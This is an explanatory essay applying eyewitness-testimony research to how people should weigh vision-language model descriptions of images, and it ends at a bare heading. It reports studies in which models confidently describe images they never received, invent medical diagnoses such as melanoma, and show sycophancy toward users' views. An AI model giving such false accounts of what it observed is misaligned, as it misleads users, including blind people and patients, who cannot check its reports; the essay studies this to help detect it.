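# What eyewitness research teaches about judging AI reports of observations

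## What eyewitness research studies, and what an AI report of an observation is

Eyewitness research studies how accurately people report events they have seen, and how someone who was not there should judge those reports. The field lies between psychology and law and is more than a century old. Wixted and Wells (2017) begin their review of it with Hugo Münsterberg, who warned in 1908 that witnesses' memories are unreliable. The fact-finder is the person who must decide from such reports what happened, which in court is a juror or a judge. A user who asks an AI model what a photograph shows, and acts on the answer without looking at the photograph, is also a fact-finder. The model's answer is a perceptual report, meaning a model's statement of what an image, video, sound, screen or log given to it contains.

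The conviction of Uriah Courtney is a well-documented case of a jury convicting the wrong man. On 24 November 2004 a man attacked a 16-year-old girl in Lemon Grove, California. Shortly before, she had noticed a man staring at her from an old truck, and she took him for the attacker. Someone later reported a similar truck, which belonged to Courtney's stepfather, and the police showed the girl six photographs, including Courtney's. According to *Uriah Courtney*, a case history by the legal organisation The Innocence Center, she answered, "Not sure, but the most similar is number 4." She was about 60% confident about Courtney and about 80% confident about the truck, but at the trial she was sure of both. Courtney's boss and a co-worker testified that he had been at work, but the jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to life. He had served eight years when new DNA tests on the girl's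 clothing excluded him and matched a felon who lived near the scene. According to a law school's news release quoted by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2013), that man "bore a striking physical resemblance to Courtney".

Nobody has suggested that the girl lied. Witnesses to crimes rarely do, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that American judges use. Her honesty therefore did little to help the jury judge how likely her report was to be correct. DNA testing has cleared more than 375 people in the United States after conviction, and about 70% of them had been convicted partly on a mistaken identification. That figure covers only known wrongful convictions. It can't give an error rate for witnesses in general because nobody knows how many identifications the police conduct, though one estimate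 is tens of thousands of cases a year.

### The witness as an instrument

The National Academies treat the witness as a biological instrument that records, recovers and reports events. As with a thermometer, we can then ask how people use it, how it works, and how well it works. In Courtney's case, the police used it by showing a witness a photo array of one suspect and five "fillers" they knew to be innocent. The science of vision and memory studies how it works. To learn how well it works, researchers stage crimes or show films of them, so that they know who the culprit is, and count the correct identifications.

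Such counts give the accuracy of witnesses under stated conditions, but not the accuracy of any one witness. The Academies discourage experts from estimating a figure for an individual because too many features of a real case are unknown. This problem is smaller for a model. No one can repeat the attack in Lemon Grove a thousand times with the same girl, but a user can run the same model on a thousand images whose contents are known. The resulting figure still applies only to images and questions like those tested.

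Psychologists sort the conditions that affect a witness's accuracy by whether investigators can control them. Estimator variables are conditions of the observation that investigators cannot control, such as distance or lighting. System variables are conditions of the questioning that they can control, such as the wording of a question or the choice of fillers. Wells (1978), in *Applied Eyewitness-Testimony Research*, drew the distinction and argued that research on system variables would usually do more good because it can prevent errors, while knowledge of estimator variables only lets a court adjust a witness's credibility afterwards. *The Role of Estimator Variables in Eyewitness Identification* notes that the distinction has long guided attempts to reduce mistaken identifications. Both sorts of variable worked against Courtney. A passer-by who also identified him was of a different race,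 and people are worse at telling apart faces of other races. Only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, although the witnesses had described a man with a goatee, and the officer who ran the procedure knew which man was the suspect.

The boundary between estimator and system variables shifts for a model. According to work reviewed in *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship*, blurring a photograph is comparable to shrinking it, and researchers can use blur to imitate the effect of distance on a witness. The closest counterpart to a witness's distance is therefore the resolution of the image. A detective cannot move the witness closer to the crime, but a user who has the original file can often send a sharper copy or crop it to the relevant part. This makes resolution a system variable up to the limit of the original recording, though nobody can change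 where the camera stood or how the scene was lit.

### The five criteria of *Manson v. Brathwaite*

American federal courts judge disputed identifications by criteria from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977). Jimmy Glover, an undercover state trooper, had bought heroin through a partly open apartment door in Hartford. A colleague who suspected Brathwaite from Glover's description left a single photograph of him in Glover's office, and two days later Glover identified it as the seller. The state conceded that showing one photograph was suggestive and that nothing had made it necessary. The Court allowed the evidence all the same, because it held that admission should turn on reliability, which a judge assesses from:

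1. the witness's opportunity to view the criminal at the time of the crime;
2. the witness's degree of attention;
3. the accuracy of the witness's earlier description of the criminal;
4. the level of certainty the witness showed at the identification;
5. the time between the crime and the identification.

The judge weighs these factors against the corrupting effect of the suggestive procedure. Glover did well on all of them. He had stood within two feet of the seller for two to three minutes in natural light, he was a trained officer on duty, he gave his description within minutes, he had no doubts, and only two days had passed. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the Court might well be upholding the conviction of an innocent man.

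Later research has qualified most of the list. The National Academies point out that close attention doesn't help if the witness was looking at the gun instead of the face. When a witness sees a stranger briefly and under stress, a good description is only weakly related to a correct identification. Certainty can be informative at the first identification if the procedures are well run, but it tends to rise afterwards without any gain in accuracy. The criteria also don't specify how much each one should change the probability that an identification is correct. Working that out requires measured error rates and a way to convert them into the probability that a report is true.

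### From error rates to the probability that a report is true

The vocabulary for this comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a user gives a model 1,000 stills from a camera at a gate and asks of each whether it shows a person. The hit rate, H, is the share of stills with a person to which the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of stills without one to which it also answers yes. The base rate, b, is the share of stills that do show a person, before any answer comes in. Of all the yes answers, the share that is correct is

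$$\frac{bH}{bH+(1-b)F}$$

Suppose a model says yes to 80% of the stills that show a person (H) and 10% of those that don't (F). If 500 of 1,000 stills show a person, the model gives 400 correct yes answers and 50 false ones, so 89% of its yes answers are right. At a quiet gate, where only 50 of the 1,000 stills show a person, the same model gives 40 correct yes answers and 95 false ones, so only 30% are right.

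The two error rates depend on two separate properties. Discriminability is how well a witness or model tells true cases from false ones. It is usually measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, on the normal curve. Here d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. The response criterion is how much evidence the witness or model needs before saying yes. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms without changing d′. If the model at the quiet gate became strict enough that its hit rate fell to 50%, its false-alarm rate would fall to about 1.7% under the standard theory.

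| Gate and criterion | People in 1,000 stills | Correct yes | False yes | Share of yes answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy gate, lenient | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Quiet gate, lenient | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Quiet gate, strict | 50 | 25 | 16 | 61% |

The strict setting makes each yes stronger evidence, but it misses half the people. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do. People's criteria also shift for such reasons. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* lists prior expectations and the penalty for false alarms as influences, and the Academies add that a witness who wants to be useful to the police may identify someone on weaker evidence.

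In a lineup, the base rate is the share of suspects who are guilty, and it depends on how good the grounds were for suspecting them. Courtney was suspected because of a truck that resembled the one the girl had seen and a general description that he fitted. A tentative identification should have raised a careful fact-finder's initial estimate of his guilt only by a limited amount, especially because the man whose DNA matched looked like Courtney, and few witnesses can tell two similar strangers apart.

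### How a vision-language model produces a report

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most current ones have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its features. The projector converts these into image tokens, units in the same format in which the language model receives pieces of words. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time. If V stands for the image tokens, T for the text of the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer Y, the probability of an answer is

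$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Each piece of the answer depends on the image, the wording of the question and what the model has already written. The model produces both correct and false descriptions through the same kind of calculation.

An image can lose detail before it reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels square, which are then averaged into 256 image tokens. Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a car's number plate 50 pixels wide could fall inside a single token. Other designs keep more detail. The model in *GroundAnything* (2026), which uses the image encoder of the Chinese model Kimi K3, turns the same number of patches into 1,024 tokens. *BtsPruner*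 (2026) explains that higher resolution improves perception but gives the language model a longer sequence to process, so developers trade detail against computation.

Some models, called "native" models, have no separate encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes several. In others, image features enter at intermediate layers of the language model. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) describes this design alongside the other two. In all of these designs, text and image together determine the answer.

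*LatentLens* (2026) gives some reason to think that usable content from an image reaches the language model. The experiment paired each of three language models with each of three image encoders and trained only the projector between them. A search for the stored representations nearest to each image token found a readable meaning for most tokens, at every layer and in all nine combinations. These results don't establish whether a given answer draws on that content or is guessed from the question.

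Skill at one visual task also does not guarantee skill at another. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* reports that psychologists gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the tests that a neurologist might give a stroke patient. The models recognised objects very well, even from outlines, but they did badly enough to meet the clinical threshold for a deficit on more than a dozen simpler tests, such as comparing the lengths of lines or matching unfamiliar shapes. Katherine Storrs, the senior researcher, called the pattern incredibly rare in people. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, and the best ones now answer most easy questions about pictures correctly. But a fact-finder cannot safely infer from a model's fluent description of a street that it can also judge which of two cars stood nearer the kerb, because abilities that go together in people may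 not go together in models.

### Looking and remembering

A human witness testifies from memory, which adds errors to those of sight. Psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, and information can be lost or changed at each stage. In Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century experiments with nonsense syllables, two-thirds of the material was forgotten after a day. Later information can also become part of a stored memory. The National Academies give the example of a witness who learns from the police that a suspect has a goatee and afterwards recalls having seen one. This is a failure of source monitoring, the ability to identify where remembered information came from. General knowledge can also cause errors at retrieval. For example, a witness may recall a gun that wasn't there because robbers often carry guns.

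A vision-language model has no counterpart to these stages while the image stays in its input. The image tokens are as available for the last word of the answer as for the first, and they do not fade if the user waits a week before asking the next question. In this respect the model is more like a person describing a photograph in hand than like the girl in Lemon Grove, and the fifth *Manson* criterion, the lapse of time, does not apply. This changes once the image leaves the input, for instance when software drops old images from a long session and keeps only the model's notes.

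But errors also occur in looking itself, and some may have the same source in people and models. Human vision fills gaps with what experience makes likely. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed observers playing cards, including impossible ones such as a red eight of spades. Observers often reported the impossible cards as normal ones and defended their answers when questioned. A language model has also learned from a vast number of examples what usually goes together. When the image tokens carry little information about a detail, the model may write what usually follows.

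### When a finding about people carries over

A finding about witnesses applies to a model's perceptual reports if its cause in people is also present in the model, or if it follows from the logic of evidence alone. Similarity between two errors is not enough, because similar errors can have different causes and need different remedies. For example, if a witness reports a weapon that wasn't there because of a false memory, an earlier interview may help. A model might make the same error because the image was too coarse, in which case a sharper image might help but asking sooner would not.

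Findings that rest on statistics meet the test at once. Three of the six men in Courtney's photo array, including Courtney, had facial hair. A witness who remembered only facial hair would have had a one in three chance of picking him, instead of the one in six chance in a fair array. The same arithmetic applies when a user offers a model six possible answers and only three fit the picture. The base rate also affects how much evidence a yes provides in the same way whether a witness or a model gives the answer.

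Whether a questioner can influence a model as they can a witness depends on the kind of influence. The officer who knew which photograph was Courtney's could have given the choice away by a glance or a pause. A model that receives only typed text cannot pick up a glance, but suggestion is still possible because the wording of the question is part of the input at every step of its answer, and models show sycophancy, a tendency to adopt the view that the user appears to hold. Only experiments on models can settle how strong the effect is and whether the precautions that protect witnesses also protect models.

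Findings about memory don't apply while the image remains in the model's input, but some apply when the model works from notes. Demeanour and the oath have no equivalent in a model. A witness under oath risks prison for perjury, and jurors believe they can read a liar's face and voice. A model faces no such penalty, and training gives it an even tone that stays much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. One finding in this area does apply, because its cause lies in the audience. The jurors mistook the girl's certainty for accuracy, and a person reading a model's report can make the same mistake.

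## Why the impression a report makes is a weak guide to its accuracy

Fact-finders who cannot compare a report with the event tend to judge it by whether the witness seems sure, remembers a lot and keeps to one story. Psychologists use staged crimes to test how well people can judge accuracy from these impressions. They record witnesses who have tried to identify the culprit, then ask people who don't know the answer which witnesses were right.

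Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, ran such a test with 487 American adults. The witnesses watched a two-minute video of a laptop theft that showed the thief clearly for about a minute. Five minutes later they looked at six photographs and either picked one or said the thief was not among them. They also answered questions on camera, including how sure they were and how well they had seen the thief. Each assessor watched recordings of two correct identifications and two false ones, without knowing how many were correct.

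The assessors believed 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the false ones. Their d′ was about 1.1, where guessing would give 0. Half of all the identifications were correct, compared with 68% of those the assessors believed, so about one in three of the identifications they believed was false. Assessors who believed a false identification were about as confident in their judgement as those who rejected it. This matters on a jury, where confident members tend to persuade the others.

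### What the better assessors paid attention to

The assessors also explained each judgement in writing. Helm and Chen compared the explanations of the 309 people who judged at least three of the four identifications correctly with those of the other 178. The more accurate group more often cited what the witness had said about the conditions: how well they had seen the thief, how much attention they had paid, how hard the choice had been and how good they were at remembering strangers' faces. These assessors also applied strict standards, and some objected that a witness was "only 80% sure" or had chosen by eliminating the other photographs.

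The less accurate group wrote more about details, consistency and hesitation. They tended to draw their own conclusions from how a witness spoke, even when the witness had plainly stated their confidence. One of them accepted an identification because the witness had given "a detailed and clear explanation". Research on lie detection has likewise found little or no value in the non-verbal cues people usually rely on.

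Helm and Chen call their study exploratory, and the split between the groups is rough. Someone guessing at random would judge at least three of four identifications correctly 31% of the time, so the better group must include some lucky guessers. The comparison shows which reasons went with good judgements, but not whether a poor assessor would improve by adopting them.

### What detail and consistency are worth

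Jurors generally rely on a witness's consistency, memory for minor details and confidence at trial, all of which are poor predictors of accuracy, according to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014). The review adds that jurors tend to overlook better predictors, such as whether the culprit wore a disguise and, above all, how the police questioned the witness.

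Detail and consistency may persuade people because many believe that memory works like a video camera. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) describes an American survey in which 63% of the public, but none of the 73 experts, agreed that it does. If it did, a lot of detail would show that the recording was good, and a change in the story would suggest a lie. But expectations and later information also shape a memory, and after suggestive questioning some people report detailed, confident memories of events that never happened. Even a true detail may be weak evidence on the point in dispute, because a witness who can describe the poster behind a shop counter may hardly have looked at the robber.

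Jurors also make too much of small inconsistencies. In most of the experiments that Helm and Chen review, even minor ones made a witness less believable. Yet researchers now think that an inconsistency is little or no evidence about the accuracy of the rest of the account. If a witness first calls a car blue and later green, at least one of the statements is wrong and jurors should doubt the colour, but the contradiction gives them little reason to doubt the witness's statement that there were two people in the car.

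### Scepticism and sensitivity

Courts often try to correct such errors by warning jurors. Helm and Chen warned some assessors that an honest and convincing witness may be wrong, and gave others benchmarks for how often witnesses are right at each level of confidence. Neither group judged significantly better than assessors who received no instruction.

In 2012, New Jersey's courts introduced a much fuller instruction, in which judges tell jurors that memory is not like a video recording and that an officer who knows which person is the suspect may influence the witness. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 mock jurors, who watched a murder trial that lasted about 35 minutes and depended on one eyewitness. In the version with a weak identification, the officer knew who the suspect was,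 asked leading questions, showed only five photographs and confirmed the witness's choice. In the version with a strong identification, the officer did not know who the suspect was, showed eight photographs and warned the witness that the culprit might not be among them.

With a standard instruction, 23% of jurors convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one. With the New Jersey instruction, those figures fell to 9% and 12%. The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half, but the gap between the weak and strong identifications stayed at three percentage points. Jurors rated their understanding of the instruction at about 5.5 out of 6, so they didn't realize they were missing anything.

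Psychologists describe this result as scepticism without sensitivity. Scepticism is a general reluctance to believe witnesses, while sensitivity is the ability to give good identifications more weight than poor ones. In signal detection theory, a more sceptical juror has a stricter response criterion and a more sensitive one has higher discriminability. Scepticism alone protects some innocent defendants but also leads to more acquittals of guilty ones. A society may accept that trade-off, but it could get the same result by raising the standard of proof, without teaching jurors anything about memory.

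An older American warning, the *Telfaire* instruction, did worse in an experiment by Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe. It left the conviction rate at 3% when the identification was weak, but reduced it from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong. Expert testimony has also mostly produced scepticism. Wise and colleagues cite a review of research before 1995 in which only two of eight experiments found that sensitivity improved.

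Training has had better results. Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students a written murder case and showed some of them 24 slides that taught a method for analysing an identification. Students using the method consider how the police interviewed the witness, then how they ran the identification, then the conditions at the crime, before reaching a conclusion. Under standard instructions, about 30% of the students convicted whether the identification was weak or strong. After the slides, 16% convicted on the weak identification and 55% on the strong one. Scepticism cannot explain the result, because convictions rose in the strong case. But one of the experimenters invented the method, and having students read a written case is very different from holding a trial.

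Helm found a similar pattern among 411 British mock jurors. Before reading the case, some read a short account of research on false memories, with examples. The account reduced convictions from 41% to 24% when the evidence was weak and left them almost unchanged, at 72% and 73%, when it was strong. The difference between these two effects was not quite statistically significant. A plain warning did not significantly change verdicts.

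In the table, a conviction on a strong identification counts as a hit and a conviction on a weak one counts as a false alarm, so d′ here measures how well the verdicts separated strong identifications from weak ones.

| What jurors received | Convictions without it: weak, strong | Convictions with it: weak, strong | d′ without | d′ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Telfaire* warning | 3%, 41% | 3%, 7% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
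| New Jersey instruction | 23%, 26% | 9%, 12% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Slides on analysing an identification | about 30%, about 30% | 16%, 55% | about 0 | 1.1 |
| Account of false-memory research | 41%, 72% | 24%, 73% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

It is not clear why the last two worked better. Helm argues that a bare warning doesn't tell jurors when a concern applies, and that jurors who hear it after the evidence have already built a story of what happened. But the New Jersey instruction was detailed, so detail alone is not enough. That experiment could also have missed a modest gain, because conviction rates were so low and each group had only about 80 jurors.

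### How people judge a model's answers

Someone who reads a model's answer to a question they can't solve is in much the same position as a juror. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated that position by showing high-school graduates answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Each group had 25 people.

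Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. An explanation that argued for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. With an explanation that argued both for and against the answer, participants accepted 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in any group. People who read the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, which gives the same overall accuracy as the two-sided explanation. These results don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

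How helpful the model's reasoning seemed was only slightly related to whether its answer was right, but it strongly affected whether participants accepted the answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers with helpful-seeming reasoning were right, compared with 44% of the others.

Explanations can also make people feel that they understand a model better than they do. In an experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *Trust Me on This* (2026) reports that naming sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation it compared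 on factual and technical questions, and that users' trust did not always match the quality of the answer.

The evidence that length or smooth prose persuades by itself is weaker. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of an assistant's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. But both changed along with the assistant's warmth and its use of personal context, so an effect of either one could have gone undetected.

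### How blind and low-vision users check image descriptions

Those experiments concern text, but blind and low-vision people rely every day on AI reports of what a picture shows, often with no way to check it. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 experienced users to point out anything unreliable in descriptions of difficult images. The descriptions came from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

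When participants had a single description of each image, they raised only 24 objections in 45 viewings. Thirteen objections were to a lack of detail and five were to wording that sounded unsure. One participant distrusted the phrase "appears to be" in a description of a baseball card. Another trusted the description of a chart because "it sounded more factual", although that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

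People mistake detail and confidence for accuracy in AI reports, as they do in eyewitness reports, and the mistake may do more harm with AI. A model can produce detail easily, and can even write a realistic description of an image it never received. It is still fair to criticize a report for lacking detail. A description of a medicine bottle that leaves out the dose is less useful, but what it does say may be correct.

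The same participants found many more errors when they could compare nine descriptions of one image. They raised 101 objections, and about 80% of their factual objections were justified, about the same share as before. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.8 to 4.8 out of 7. Part of the increase in errors found is to be expected, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. Some participants also read too much into differences between the descriptions, as jurors do with testimony. One rejected a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it.

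Outside the laboratory, users often judge a description by whether it makes sense. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools about identifying household products. More than half said they rarely or never checked a description with a sighted person, and over 45% relied mostly or almost always on AI to read medicine labels. Common sense can reveal the error when a tool mistakes green beans for spark plugs, but it helps less when the tool mistakes garlic powder for turmeric, because both are plausible in a kitchen. One respondent discovered an error about a medicine only because the prescription was taking too long to finish.

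### Warnings to users, and what to judge first

Warnings about AI have so far had little effect on what people do with its answers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in AI-generated information. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. Labels that described the sycophancy lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had limited effect on its influence over them. Wise and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment on expert testimony, in which participants seemed to understand what the expert told them but did not apply it to the witness.

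Measures of trust alone cannot show whether a warning works. A developer can test one by collecting reports whose accuracy is known, showing the warning to half of a group of users, and counting how many correct and wrong reports each half accepts. If the warning lowers acceptance of both alike, it has only made users more sceptical. *Beyond Belief* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that judge whether claims are credible. Several interventions made a small Llama model clearly stricter but hardly changed its ability to tell true claims from false ones. A simple forewarning improved that ability in a Gemma model. Since a warning that works for one judge may fail for another, developers need to test it on the people who will read it.

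The jury experiments with the best results directed attention to how the evidence was produced. The equivalent for an AI report on an image is to check the image's quality and the model's measured accuracy on similar images before considering how convincing the report sounds. When Garg and colleagues tested four models on photographs of products taken by blind people, the best model identified 98% of the products in clear photographs. The best result fell to 75% for photographs with blur, bad framing or similar faults, and to 69% for those with several faults at once. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so a user needs current figures for the model in use.

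A blind user may not know that a photograph is blurred, and respondents to the survey said that existing tools gave them only limited help to find out. The makers of these tools are better placed to provide this information. They could state the photograph's quality and the model's accuracy on similar photographs, ideally before the description, so that users know how much to rely on the description before they picture the scene.

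## Checking that the model had something to observe

The quality of a photograph matters only if the model received the photograph. Courts first check whether a human witness was able to observe the event. Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a witness testify only if there is evidence that the witness has personal knowledge of the matter, and the opportunity to view is the first of the *Manson* criteria. Rule 602 is easy to satisfy, because a witness's own statement that they were there and saw the event can be enough. This usually works with people, since someone who was across town during a robbery normally knows it. But a vision-language model may describe a photograph in detail when the user forgot to attach one, so a model's statement that it is looking at an image does not establish that it received one.

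### How people tell what they saw from what they imagined

Honest people can also be wrong about whether they saw something. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring in which people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. In *Reality Monitoring* (1981), Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that people infer the origin of a memory from its qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while those of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. People can therefore mistake an imagined event for a real one when they imagined it vividly and with little effort.

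In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the account to other sources, such as what a witness heard from someone else. They distinguished quick judgements based on how a memory feels from slower reasoning about whether it could be true. A witness who has a vivid but false memory of seeing a street from a window may correct it by reasoning that nobody could have seen the street from there.

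A Dutch study found this failure on a large scale. In 1992 a cargo plane crashed into an apartment building in Amsterdam, and no television film of the impact existed. In *Crashing Memories and the Problem of "Source Monitoring"* (1996), Hans Crombag, Willem Wagenaar and Peter van Koppen asked people whether they had seen the film of the plane hitting the building, and more than half said yes. The question implied that there was a film, and news coverage of the aftermath had made the crash easy to picture.

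### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran a similar test on AI models. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and paintings, and sent them to the models without any images. GPT-5 checked each answer for a mention of the missing image or a sign of uncertainty. An answer with neither counted as a "mirage", the researchers' term for a confident description of an image that the model never received. This scoring may slightly overstate the problem, because a general answer that described no image would also count.

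The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify an object in the sky, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon, and each cited features it could supposedly see.

The rate depended heavily on the surrounding text. Developers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves its answers about real images. With that instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than in the programming interfaces that other software uses to call the models. But the difference disappeared when the researchers added a line saying there was one attachment. Software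 could easily add such a line even when an upload had failed.

Diagnosing an image that was never supplied could harm patients. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a brain scan and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each without supplying any image. The model named diseases more often than it gave normal findings and refusals combined, and heart attack and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. The prompt asked for a final diagnosis, which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. But patients also ask for diagnoses, and one whose photograph failed to upload could be told that they have skin cancer.

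### Later models

Newer models have not steadily improved. OpenAI removes the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and measures how often a model answers anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 87% for its o3 model and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

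Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 34% for GPT-5.1 and 89% for GPT-5.2 on questions with strict output rules, such as an instruction to reply only with a whole number. OpenAI attributed the increase to GPT-5.2 putting the instruction ahead of declining to answer. That can account for only part of the increase, because the rate still rose from 34% to 54% under lenient rules. Still, the explanation suggests letting the model reply that it cannot tell, as a simple precaution.

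*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Each question was paired with four images: the right one, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of a different kind, and a black rectangle. Three quarters of the inputs could not support an answer, but even the best model answered about 76% of those, and the weakest answered essentially all of them. Asking a model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering helped the more capable models, but the weaker ones still accepted most of the wrong images. Models released since then may do better, but the swings between OpenAI's versions are a good reason to test the version in use.

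### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way developers train these models. A model in training receives an image V and a question Q, and the training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the correct answer A. The penalty for a poor prediction is called the loss. If H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, the lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), and the lowest for a model that ignores it is H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

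$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If yes and no are equally common, a model that ignores the image loses 1 bit per question. If yes is correct 90% of the time, it loses only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are, the less training pushes the model to use the image.

The training data also pair every question with its image, so nothing penalises a confident answer when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had seen the most typical image for the question. Their explanation is an assumption, but it fits the medical results, because people tend to collect and publish scans that show something wrong.

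To fix this, they added the missing cases. They retrained ten models on 3,000 questions, each paired with the right image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and taught the models to decline in the last three cases. The rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models no longer produced mirages on blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. However, the models also declined some questions they should have answered. Across four training runs, one model declined to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of the valid images.

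### Correct answers without the image

A model can also answer questions correctly about an image it never received, which makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of image and video understanding, first with the images and then without them. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

This overstates how much the models could work out from the text, because some correct answers were lucky guesses. MicroVQA asks multiple-choice questions about microscope images, with up to five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 62% with them, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% and 69%. If we subtract 20 points from each score to account for guessing, GPT-5.1's score without images was 57% of its score with them, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 25%. Gemini 3 Pro also gained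 more from the images (37 points) than it scored without them (32 points), although Asadi and colleagues state the reverse for every model on every test.

The image also helped much more in some subjects than in others. Across the ten subjects that Ahmed and colleagues studied, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

The most extreme result came from a small language model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading model and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned which answers tend to be correct on that test, so a high score there is weak evidence that any model can read X-rays.

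One way to fix such a test is to delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three tests, deleting any question that at least one of three models answered correctly, and removed about three quarters of the questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so luck may account for many of the deletions. On the MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15% with the images, which is worse than random guessing, probably because the deletions had left mostly questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Asadi and colleagues accept that scores on the reduced tests are useful only for comparing the models involved.

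The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests. On one of them, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They interpret this to mean that a model acting as if it has an image uses patterns that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. However, the added instruction also asked for a written reason, and a test of one model cannot separate the effect of that request from the effect of being told the image was gone. Either way, someone who wants to know how a model answers without an image should remove it without telling the model.

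### Whether a model can report the source of its content

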